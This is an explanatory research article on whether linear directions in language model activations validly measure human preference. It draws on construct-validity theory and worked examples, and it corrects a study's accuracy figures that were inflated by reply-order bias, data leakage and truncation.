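# Validating internal representation directions as measures of human preference

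## What a preference direction is and what would make it valid

A preference direction is a fixed vector that researchers use to turn a language model's internal state into a score for a reply, assuming that people would prefer replies with higher scores. Computing the score takes only one more line of arithmetic, because the model already computes its internal state when it reads a reply. The assumption is harder to justify, because a score can rise with features of a reply that people do not care about. Psychologists have faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality since the 1950s, under the name of construct validity, and much of their work applies to preference directions too.

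Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a carpet. Reply A lists three steps. Reply B lists the same steps, adds a warning about bleach and ends with a friendly line. A person reads both and picks B. A researcher then runs a language model on the question followed by reply A, then on the question followed by reply B, and keeps one vector of numbers from each run, h_A and h_B. A direction w is a vector with the same number of entries. It gives the replies the scores w · h_A and w · h_B, where the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If w · h_B is larger, the direction ranks the pair as the person did, but this agreement alone does not show that w measures how much people prefer a reply.

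Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, ran this comparison on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which passes every token through the same layers four times. The human choices came from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people picked one of two final replies to the same conversation. Kirin fitted a direction on 32,000 pairs and tested it on 8,000 others. The preferred reply got the higher score in 61.5% of the test pairs, compared with 51.8% for always picking the longer reply.

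So the direction carries a little information about human choices, but it is unclear what that information is. The person in the carpet example may have liked the warning, the friendliness or the extra detail, and a direction that tracked any one of these would rank B first.

### Activations, probes and reward models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation, or hidden state. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token. Researchers usually read activations from this running vector, which is called the residual stream.

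A direction is a fixed vector in the model's activation space, and projecting an activation onto it gives the score. Many directions come from a probe, a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a label from the activations of a frozen model (one whose weights stay fixed). For human preference, the labels come from preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for instance, trains a probe at every layer on the difference between the last-token activations of the two replies.

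A reward model also learns from preference pairs, but training usually changes the whole network. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a reward model as a function that maps a prompt and a response to a real number, with higher numbers for preferable responses to the same prompt. Preference pairs don't compare responses to different prompts, so a higher score for a poem than for a piece of tax advice need not mean anything. The model's last step is often itself a projection onto the weight vector of its reward head, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, uses that vector as the axis of all its analyses.

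A researcher can also use a direction to steer a model, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. A direction that predicts well may still steer badly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer correctly more often, and none consistently changed its success rate on held-out questions. Those tests were small and concerned correctness, not preference, but they are a reason to distinguish prediction from steering.

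### Human choices, reward scores and a model's own choices

Papers use the word "preference" for at least three quantities, and a direction that measures one of them may measure the others poorly or not at all.

Kirin's probe predicts the choices of human annotators. Those choices are themselves a measurement of what the annotators prefer, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the measurement is often poor. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a language model against a reward model.) They draw on survey research, which has long found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They expect preferences to be stable where one reply is clearly better, but they worry about judgments of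 harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

A reward model's score predicts such choices, but the predictions are wrong often enough to matter. *DualEval* (2026) reports that, on pairs of replies with a clear human winner, a proprietary reward model picked that winner 71.5% to 87.5% of the time, depending on the subject, and a public one 57.3% to 70.8%. Agreement is lower on tasks further from the training task. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares reward models' rankings with those of EloEverything, where people say which of two things they rank higher. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.29. This comparison is hard for the models, since the items were not replies and the human raters had images to go on. But the reward models also differed among themselves. A probe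 that perfectly reproduces one reward model's scores therefore reproduces its errors too, and its agreement with people remains to be shown.

Other directions predict or influence a language model's own choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered two models pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose to do. They used these choices to compute a utility for every task, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the residual stream. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. They also steered Gemma by adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. The chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% at the most negative steering strength to about 99% at the most positive.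 Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, also changed a model's choices between two meaningless "zones" by first steering it towards a positive or negative internal state in one of them.

These results are far stronger than the 61.5% result, but they concern a different construct. Gilg and colleagues call their direction a "preference vector", but its labels contain no human preferences, and it ranks tasks. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the vector scored harmful tasks above benign ones. That is a success for a measure of the model's current inclinations, but a measure of what people prefer should not change with the model's persona.

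### Whose preference, over which replies, under which instructions

A claim that a direction measures "human preference" is too loose to test. Each of the missing specifications can change the answer.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently in two annotation datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A direction fitted to the original labels would therefore have a different target from one fitted to the remaining labels.

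Accuracy also depends on the kind of reply being judged. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on a benchmark focused on correctness. On everyday subjective requests, all seven scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, and two models that were 12.8 points apart on the first benchmark scored nearly the same. The paper reports 70 to 80% agreement between human labellers, so on requests like these even an excellent measure of the typical person's taste would miss many individual choices. Kirin's figure should therefore not be compared with 100% either.

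Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators interpret instructions differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, but they have answered different questions. Models are at least as sensitive to the form of the question. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations, using five prompt formats. Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another was specific to the combination of model, format and outcome. Only 12.4% would persist if the format changed. This result concerns models' own choices and does not transfer to people, but a definition of either human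 or model preference has to include the question used to elicit it.

A usable definition of human preference for a reply might be the share of adult English speakers who would choose it over another reply when asked which is the more useful answer to a household question. This definition is narrow, and a researcher can find out if a direction fails to measure it.

### Construct validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed tests of qualities that have no definitive measure. They called such a quality, postulated to explain how people score, a construct. In their example, a test, X, correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation can be reported without further evidence, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs support, because X might instead measure academic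 ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that X also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against ambition. Together these findings make a good case that X measures anxiety, though another finding could still overturn it.

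The evidence here supports an interpretation of the score. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same 61.5% result can adequately support the claim that the score predicts HH-RLHF choices better than chance, but poorly support the claim that it measures what people prefer.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two kinds of evidence in the anxiety example. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same construct, such as the test and the fraternity brothers. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not respond to other constructs, such as ambition. A test can fail by correlating too highly with something it was supposed to differ from. The multitrait-multimethod matrix presents both kinds of evidence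 together for several traits and methods.

They also placed reliability and validity on the same scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, such as the same anxiety test given a week apart. Validity is shown by agreement between methods as different as possible. The 8,000 held-out pairs on which Kirin tested the direction were new, but they came from the same collection effort as the training pairs and had the same kind of label. High accuracy on them is therefore nearer the reliability end of the scale than high accuracy with other people, other instructions and another way of asking would be.

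A score can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If a researcher refits a direction on a second sample of pairs and the replies keep their order, the score is reliable, but a direction that tracked only friendliness could easily pass that check. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will likewise produce consistent labels that measure the wrong thing. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) makes a similar point that when language models label text for social scientists, a close match with human annotations does not establish that the labels capture the intended concept.

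Klein (2026) argues in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that even high accuracy cannot make up for missing discriminant evidence. Applied to replies, the argument goes as follows. Let T be 1 for a reply people prefer and 0 for one they do not, and let N be 1 if the reply ends on a friendly line and 0 if it does not. The scores T and T + 0.5N both separate the two groups perfectly, because the second gives every preferred reply at least 1 and every other reply at most 0.5. But only the second score rises when someone adds a friendly line that leaves people's preference unchanged. Klein calls an attribute like N, which is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it, a nuisance.

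Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, find the same gap in social science, where researchers call the distance between text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) "novelty" or "creativity". They prove that, without further assumptions, embeddings learned from unlabelled text cannot isolate a construct from topic, style or length. The proof does not cover preference probes, which use labels, but Klein's example shows that labels do not close the gap either.

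*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as a preference score would if it registered tone but missed factual errors. It can also include variance from something else, as a history exam score does when the questions are hard to read. Messick conceded that the boundary of a construct is contentious, and for preference it certainly is. Friendliness is a nuisance if the construct is which reply better helps someone remove a wine stain, but it is part of the construct if that is which reply people enjoy reading. No experiment can settle this until someone has defined the construct.

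Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists carried out the validation programme proposed in 1955, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### What depends on the score

Messick counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. The uses of preference scores are familiar from reward models. *GRAM* (2025) lists ranking candidate replies and supplying the reward for fine-tuning. Developers can also filter by score, keeping only high-scoring replies as training data. A direction could serve all these purposes with much less computation. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) takes this approach in mathematics. A simple linear classifier on averaged hidden states distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning about 80% of the time, and the paper builds a lightweight linear reward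 model on that finding. Researchers can check such a score against answer keys in mathematics, but there is no answer key for preference.

Even a small impurity in a preference score matters when the score is used to select replies. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that preference and friendliness vary independently across replies, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score is preference plus half of friendliness. The best-scoring of 16 replies will then be, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in preference and about 0.8 above it in friendliness. People get better replies, but the replies are also noticeably friendlier, which people did not ask for. Checking only whether preference had gone up would not reveal this. Filtering replies by the same score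 passes the bias toward friendliness on to any model trained on those that remain.

Training on the score is riskier still, because each update can move the model further towards whatever raises the score, well beyond the range of replies used to test the direction. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes this kind of reward, using a model's internal features as supervision for open-ended tasks. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several methods that derive a reward signal from internal representations, some of them for reinforcement learning.

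Cronbach and Meehl required evidence that a test was valid before anyone relied on it. Until then, people could use it only to suggest hypotheses for other evidence to confirm. By that rule, a developer may use an untested direction to choose which replies people should look at next, but may not use it to train a model until there is evidence that it measures preference.

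## How a direction is extracted and turned into a score

To make a preference direction, a researcher chooses labelled replies, a layer, a token position and a formula for fitting the vector. The researcher then scores a new reply by projecting its activation from the same layer and position onto that vector. Each choice affects what the score measures, and changing the formula alone can reverse the ranking of two replies.

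### Labels, layers and token positions

A fitted vector can only reflect differences between the replies labeled chosen and those labeled rejected, and the labels need not come from people. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a linear scoring head on pairs such as a real image caption and an altered version. The paper calls the output a reward, but no person judged which caption was better, so the head learns whatever distinguishes real captions from altered ones.

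How the two members of a pair differ also matters. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers that locate a concept in a model's activations and use it to control the model. They favour matched pairs, which come from a single example and differ in the concept, because these isolate the concept from other things that could vary. A preference pair is only partly matched, because the two replies share a prompt but can differ in length, tone, formatting and accuracy at once, as the two wine-stain replies did.

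Researchers often compute a direction at every layer and keep the one that works best. They usually take the activation at the last token or the mean activation over the reply. The last token's activation can draw on all the text before it, and reward models normally compute the score there. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes scoring at the last token as the standard recipe, which discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

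*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using linear probes on two sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. Average accuracy across four benchmarks and both sizes was 66.5% with the end-of-turn token, 64.9% with the mean over the answer and 67.0% with both. Using only the final layer instead of six lowered accuracy by about half a point. Position and layer made little difference to accuracy in these tests, though they could still change how strongly a score depends on length or style.

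### Formulas for the vector

The simplest formula is the difference of class means:

w = μ_chosen − μ_rejected

Here μ_chosen is the average activation over the chosen replies and μ_rejected is the average over the rejected ones. With complete pairs, μ_chosen − μ_rejected equals the average of the pair differences, h_chosen − h_rejected. The formula requires no training and can be computed even with very few pairs.

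Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference but also takes into account how much replies vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ_chosen − μ_rejected)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate of the activation varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on anything that varies widely among replies with the same label. Σ is hard to estimate because an activation has thousands of coordinates, and with only 100 pairs the estimated matrix has no inverse. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* used this method to get its 80% result for correct reasoning, but first had to compress the activations to 50 dimensions because the discriminant otherwise overfitted.

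Logistic regression on pair differences finds the w that makes the observed choices most probable, under the assumption that

P(chosen reply wins) = σ(w · (h_chosen − h_rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula has no intercept, so swapping the two replies turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3, as it should.

When the labels are numbers instead of choices, researchers can use ridge regression. It finds the w and b that minimise

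Σᵢ (uᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where Σᵢ is a sum over the training items, uᵢ is the number attached to item i, and α sets a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. Gilg and colleagues used ridge regression for their task utilities, which came from a model's own choices and not from people's.

A reward head has the same linear form:

r = w · h + b

In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), h is the top layer's activation at the end token. The paper calls h a "preference representation" after training on preference data, but the name describes how h was produced and is not evidence of what it contains. Because training has usually changed the rest of the network too, the head's w applies only to that reward model's activations.

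### From choices between replies to a score for each one

The logistic formula is a case of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every reply has a hidden reward, r, and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

A reward gap of 0 between responses A and B gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. If the reward is a linear function of the activation, r = w · h + b, the gap is w · h_A − w · h_B, because b cancels. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model with this reward is therefore the same calculation as logistic regression on activation differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences. It treats the Bradley-Terry model as useful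 for its simple loss, not as a full account of why people's preferences vary.

The same algebra settles what a linear pairwise probe can learn:

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

A linear probe trained on pairs of replies also gives each reply its own score, and its comparison of two replies is the difference between their scores. Success on pairs therefore cannot show that the model represents preference as a relation between replies. The scores always produce a consistent ranking, so if people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no direction could reproduce all three choices.

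Training on pairs and training on single replies can still give different vectors. Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other removes whatever they share, while a probe that labels single replies as chosen or rejected is exposed to all the variation between prompts. The results can be close, though. Kirin got 61.5% with pairwise training and 60.8% when a probe trained on single replies ranked the same pairs.

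The algebra also shows why scores for replies to different prompts need not be comparable, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* notes the same limit. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply to just one prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The pairs alone therefore cannot justify keeping every reply that scores above 0.8, whatever the prompt.

### An example with quality and length

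Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, quality and length, each in arbitrary units. Quality is the construct we want to measure, so length is a nuisance variable. Suppose also that chosen replies are on average 1.0 unit better and 0.8 units longer than rejected ones, so length is also a confound.

The difference of class means is (1.0, 0.8). Dividing it by its length, √(1.0² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.281, gives a unit vector of about (0.781, 0.625) and does not affect any ranking. Suppose one new reply is a unit better than a baseline reply, and another is no better than the baseline but two units longer. The first scores 0.781 above the baseline and the second scores 2 × 0.625 = 1.25 above it, so the longer reply ranks above the better one.

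Linear discriminant analysis also uses the variances. Suppose quality and length are uncorrelated within each class, with variances of 1 and 4. The formula divides each component of the mean difference by the corresponding variance, which gives (1.0/1, 0.8/4) = (1.0, 0.2), or about (0.98, 0.20) as a unit vector. The better reply now gains 0.98 and the longer one 0.39, so their order reverses even though the data and labels are the same.

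The table adds a direction that measures quality alone. Its last column assumes that the distributions are normal and that the two replies in a pair vary independently.

| Direction (quality, length) | Gain from 1 unit of quality | Gain from 2 units of length | Pairs ranked as labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (0.78, 0.62) | 0.78 | 1.25 | 73% |
| Linear discriminant (0.98, 0.20) | 0.98 | 0.39 | 78% |
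| Quality alone (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 76% |

The discriminant is the most accurate of the three directions, but it is not the purest measure of quality. In this example, length helps predict the labels even when quality is known, as would happen if annotators sometimes rewarded length for its own sake. A researcher who chose the direction with the highest held-out accuracy would therefore reject the one that measures only quality.

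The discriminant reduces the weight on length because length varies a lot within each class, which makes it a noisy guide to the label. The formula doesn't take into account which attribute the researcher wants to measure. If the variance of length were 0.25 instead of 4, it would give weights of 1.0 on quality and 3.2 on length, so one extra unit of length would raise the score more than three extra units of quality.

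Logistic regression on the pair differences approaches the discriminant direction in this example as the number of pairs grows. A strong penalty on large weights moves it back towards the difference of means. In ridge regression on labels of 1 and 0, for example, the penalty acts like a constant added to both variances. Adding 6 gives the direction (1.0/7, 0.8/10), so a unit of length adds 0.56 times as much to the score as a unit of quality, and the longer reply again scores higher. Researchers usually set the penalty to improve prediction, but it can also change how much a score depends on a nuisance.

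Wehner and colleagues describe another common method, which takes the first principal component of the pair differences, the direction along which they vary most. They also report the objection that this direction may not be the one that separates the classes. In the example, the first principal component would be length, with no weight on quality.

Real activations have no coordinates labeled "quality" and "length". A researcher sees only the accuracy of a fitted vector, and has to find out in some other way how much of that accuracy comes from quality and how much from length.

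### Published methods and the labels behind them

An early method, RAHF (representation alignment from human feedback), used the difference between preferred and dispreferred states to change a model's behaviour. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on preference pairs, so that it would write preferred replies under one instruction and dispreferred replies under another. They ran the model on the same reply under each instruction and subtracted the activations. They then trained a small set of additional weights to shift the model's activations by five times that difference. RAHF relies on the same kind of subtraction but does not produce one fixed direction, because the difference varies from token to token.

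On AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with those of an older model, RAHF won 87.4% of comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, won 83.7%. Human volunteers who compared the two methods favoured RAHF in 41% of cases and DPO in 21%, with the rest ties. RAHF's AlpacaEval win rate depended heavily on the strength of the shift, and was 70.3% at one times the difference and 67.5% at ten times.

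Unlike the volunteers' choices, the training labels are not evidence about human preference. Liu and colleagues describe their pairs, which come from the UltraFeedback dataset, as human preferences, but the dataset's developers describe its ratings as AI feedback. During extraction, both activations come from the same reply, so the length of the text cannot differ between them. Sentiment, however, is part of the contrast, because the preferred instruction asks for replies that are "positive", "interesting" and "agreeable", while the dispreferred one allows "negative", "boring" and "offensive" replies. The paper reports tests of general ability and of recognising harmful statements, but none of whether the altered model wrote longer or more cheerful replies, which both the volunteers and GPT-4 might have favoured.

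La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, use the difference of class means directly. From 100 pairs, they compute a candidate vector at each of several layers and template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat format places after the user's message. They keep the candidate with the largest projection onto the average activation of the chosen replies, and steer the model with it. Although the title refers to preference, the labels concern correctness. The pairs contrast better and worse solutions to maths problems or coding tasks. La Cava and Tagarelli chose these tasks because the answers can usually be marked right or wrong.

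Averaged over five models, the maths vector raised scores on GSM8K (school maths problems) by 14% and the coding vector raised scores on HumanEval (programming tasks) by 22%, both relative to the original scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, went from 0.72 to 0.82 on GSM8K. These figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the best combination of random seed, token position, layer and strength in a grid search. Scores on five other benchmarks, used to check for damage to general ability, mostly changed little. La Cava and Tagarelli did not test for changes in length or style, so the maths vector may have worked partly by making the models write out more steps. They also used the vectors only for steering and did not measure how well a vector's projection ranks replies.

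Scoring is the whole purpose of the linear reward in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, which the paper calls SWIFT. At each token t, it joins the activations from all layers into one long vector h_t and computes two projections. One gives a token reward, r_t. The other passes through σ to give a weight, g_t, between 0 and 1. The score for the whole reply is the weighted average:

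R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

SWIFT is trained on single replies, each labeled by whether it reached the correct final answer. In best-of-N sampling on MATH, a set of competition problems, SWIFT chose a correct reply 57.5% of the time, averaged over three models and three values of N. The best conventional reward model scored 52.9% and has about 7.5 billion parameters, while SWIFT has at most 300,000. Training SWIFT on pairs of replies instead gave 57.0%, so the two ways of training again produced similar results.

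Some of the largest positive and negative contributions to SWIFT's score come from the end-of-turn marker and words such as "answer" and "boxed". The researchers prompted the models to put their final answer in a box, and they cut replies off at 1,024 tokens. A reply that was cut off would usually be wrong and lack both the box and the end marker. Some of SWIFT's success could therefore come from detecting unfinished or badly formatted replies. The paper includes no test that holds length or format fixed.

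Preference labels appear harder to predict than correctness. *OR Else* (2026) trained a small nonlinear head on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model using 8,000 preference pairs. The head ranked only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly. The paper then used the head's output as the reward in every later training run.

Wang and colleagues come closer to validating a linear score against human judgments. They trained Qwen3 as a reward model on 95,017 preference pairs, froze it, and fitted five linear probes to its activations to predict two AI models' ratings of accuracy, instruction following, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. The final score is the mean of the five outputs. They then tested it on 1,000 pairs of replies from educational applications, for which professional teachers had chosen the better reply. The score agreed with the teachers on 61.5% of pairs with the smaller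 Qwen3 model and 64.4% with the larger one, compared with 56.5% for the best conventional reward model tested. The teachers' choices were not used in the fitting, so this is convergent evidence, though the agreement is modest.

They also tested whether the scores respond to features other than the ones they are meant to measure. One benchmark, RM-Bench, presents good and bad answers in three styles, from concise text to detailed text with formatting, and the score ranked about 73% of its comparisons correctly. In another test, an AI model rewrote 200 good replies to make them worse in one respect at a time, and human reviewers corrected the edits. When the edits targeted a probe's own quality, its output fell more than those of the other four probes. But making replies less clear lowered the compliance probe's output by 0.86 points on its five-point scale, compared with 0.63 for making them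 less compliant. The clarity edits may have been more severe. Even so, a low compliance score could easily mean that a reply followed its instructions but was badly written.

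## How leakage, reply order and truncation distort accuracy

Kirin's probe predicted human choices with 61.5% accuracy, a figure that replaced an earlier 84.5%. The three main results in the first version of the study, *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, published in April 2026, were all badly wrong. An erratum in July corrected errors in reply order and data splitting, and a third version in November also corrected a truncation error.

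| Accuracy on human choices in HH-RLHF | April | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear evaluator, pairs | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe, pairs | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe, single replies | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.9% |

Chance is 50% in every row. The evaluator is a small neural network with about 5 million parameters. It takes the activations of both replies as input and outputs one number, with a positive number favouring the first reply. The language model, Ouro, stayed frozen throughout.

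The 95.2% accuracy was suspicious from the start because the April paper put disagreement among annotators at 25–30% and the usual accuracy of full reward models on this dataset at 72–75%. Kirin suggested that the evaluator was measuring consistency with the model's own values, which could exceed its agreement with annotators. But the test labels were the annotators' choices, so accuracy could only measure agreement with them, and Kirin withdrew the explanation in July. A confidence interval would not have revealed the flaw. When Kirin reran the flawed test, it gave 94.8%, with a narrow interval from 94.3% to 95.3%.

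### When the preferred reply always comes first

Kirin tested one of its early evaluators on pairs where the preferred reply always came first, and counted a positive output as correct. A network that ignores both replies and always outputs a positive number scores 100% on such a test. The evaluator behaved this way, giving about +13 to every pair. Kirin discovered the problem by swapping the replies. For one pair, the output only fell from 13.16 to 13.05.

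The evaluator that produced the 95.2% figure responded to the content of the replies, but it also favoured whichever came first. In Kirin's rerun, it judged 94.8% of pairs correctly when the preferred reply came first and 19.5% when it came second. The cause is not entirely clear, because the July erratum describes training with the preferred reply always first, while the April paper describes swapping half of the training pairs at random.

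Scoring each pair in both orders separates the two influences. If f(A, B) is the output when A comes first, then

content part = [f(A, B) − f(B, A)] / 2

order part = [f(A, B) + f(B, A)] / 2

The parts add up to f(A, B). Swapping the replies reverses the sign of the content part and leaves the order part unchanged. Here is an example with three pairs:

| Pair | Output, preferred reply first | Output, preferred reply second | Content part | Order part |
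|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.9 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.6 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| 3 | +2.8 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 |

When the preferred reply comes first, all three outputs are positive, so accuracy is 100%. When it comes second, the correct output is negative, but only pair 3's output is negative, so accuracy is 33%. The content part has the right sign for pairs 1 and 3, so its accuracy is 67%.

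In Kirin's evaluator, the order part averaged +1.26, about 1.5 times as large as the content part. The content part had the right sign on 64.7% of pairs, which is the corrected accuracy. Averaging the accuracies for the two orders would give only 57%, because that average still includes errors from the order offset.

Kirin had already compared the two reply orders in April. The outputs correlated at −0.94 over 100 examples, which Kirin took as a sign that the evaluator was sound. But adding a constant to every output does not change a correlation. In the table above, the two columns of outputs correlate at exactly −1, even though the offset turns a wrong verdict on pair 2 into a right one.

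The offset's disappearance probably also explains much of another April result, an apparent decline in accuracy from 95.2% after the second pass through the training data to 62.4% after the fifth. The average order part fell from about +1.26 to −0.19 over the same passes, which makes this a better explanation than overfitting, which Kirin blamed.

The choice made by a linear pairwise probe with no intercept cannot depend on which reply comes first, because swapping the replies only flips the sign of w · (h_A − h_B). With an intercept, the choice can depend on order. If every training row is the chosen activation minus the rejected one, a large positive intercept is enough to classify every row correctly.

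### When rows from one pair fall on both sides of the split

Including each pair in both orders is a common way to stop order from predicting the label. For each pair, Kirin's linear probe used one row for Δ = h_chosen − h_rejected, labeled 1, and another for −Δ, labeled 0. The training/test split was mistakenly randomized by row instead of by pair, so many test rows were exact negatives of training rows.

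Since w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ), a probe that gets Δ right also gets −Δ right, even if it has only memorised the answer. Suppose a coin toss had decided which reply in each pair was "preferred", and 80% of the rows went into training. About 80% of the test rows would have their twin in the training set. A probe flexible enough to fit every training row would get all of those right and about half of the others, so it would score about 90% on random labels. Kirin's April probe was probably that flexible, since it had at least 2,048 weights and only about 1,000 training examples.

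In the single-reply probe, the same mistake lowered accuracy. Each reply was a separate row labelled "chosen" or "rejected", and 74% of test rows had their partner in the training set. The two replies in a pair have opposite labels but similar activations, because they follow the same conversation. A probe that has memorised one as "chosen" therefore tends to label the other "chosen" too, which is always wrong. Accuracy was 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin interpreted this as evidence that the model does not represent preference as a property of a single reply, and made it a central finding.

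*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports the same problem with a probe for conflicts between a text and a model's memory. Each example had a conflicting and a non-conflicting version. At one layer, accuracy was 24.4% when Yen split the data by row and 56% when Yen kept both versions of an example on the same side of the split.

The remedy is to assign each whole pair to one side of the split, then count the pairs that appear on both sides and stop unless the count is zero, as it is in Kirin's corrected split. If a dataset contains several pairs from one conversation, they should all stay on the same side. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies 317 million human preference judgments, splits its data by context, such as the prompt or question.

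The effect of leakage varies between detectors and datasets. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests detectors of false answers on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A small neural network on Llama activations reached an AUROC of .904 with a random split, but only .765 with a grouped split, which keeps all questions about a scientist on the same side. Another detector scored .917 with the random split and .908 with the grouped one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC for detecting errors by no more than .003. A researcher has to run a grouped split to find out how much leakage affects a particular result.

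Leakage and reply order need separate checks. The evaluator's training and test pairs were properly separated, so inspecting the split would not have revealed the order offset. The swap test would have missed the leak in the linear probe, because the probe's output reversed sign perfectly when the replies were swapped.

### When truncation removes the replies

After the July corrections, the linear probe's accuracy was still too low. HH-RLHF stores each pair as two copies of a conversation that differ only in the final reply. Software usually truncates texts that exceed a maximum number of tokens, and truncating from the right removes the end first. If the conversation before the reply is longer than the limit, truncation removes both replies and makes the two texts identical.

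This happened in 615 of Kirin's 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 had the same text to begin with. A direction gives identical texts identical scores, so all 649 pairs were ties. If ties count as errors, a probe that ranks 61.5% of the other 7,351 pairs correctly will score 56.5% on the full set, which is the figure Kirin reported in July. The ties could therefore account for the whole difference between the July and November results.

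The April paper padded short texts on the left to keep the replies at the end of the sequence. But padding and truncation are separate settings, and a program can pad short texts on the left while cutting long ones on the right. Cutting on the left removes the oldest part of the conversation instead of the final reply.

Comparing the two token sequences in each pair will find the pairs that truncation has made identical, but not replies that lost only their second half. A researcher should also count the replies that lost any tokens, because the annotator read the whole reply and the probe scores only part of it. Longer replies lose more tokens, which can also distort the relation between score and length.

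### What the corrected figures support

With 8,000 test pairs, the 61.5% accuracy has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, so the probe predicts human choices better than chance. The single-reply probe's accuracy is lower, at 54.9%, because labelling replies one at a time is a harder task that requires one cutoff to work for every prompt.

The April paper dismissed simple explanations on weak evidence. It reported that the size of the activation vector identified preferred replies with 43% accuracy, and concluded that size did not separate preferred replies from rejected ones. But each choice is between two replies, so reversing the rule would give 57% accuracy. The November version has better baselines. A regression on reply length and activation size reaches 52.9%, slightly above the 51.8% from always picking the longer reply.

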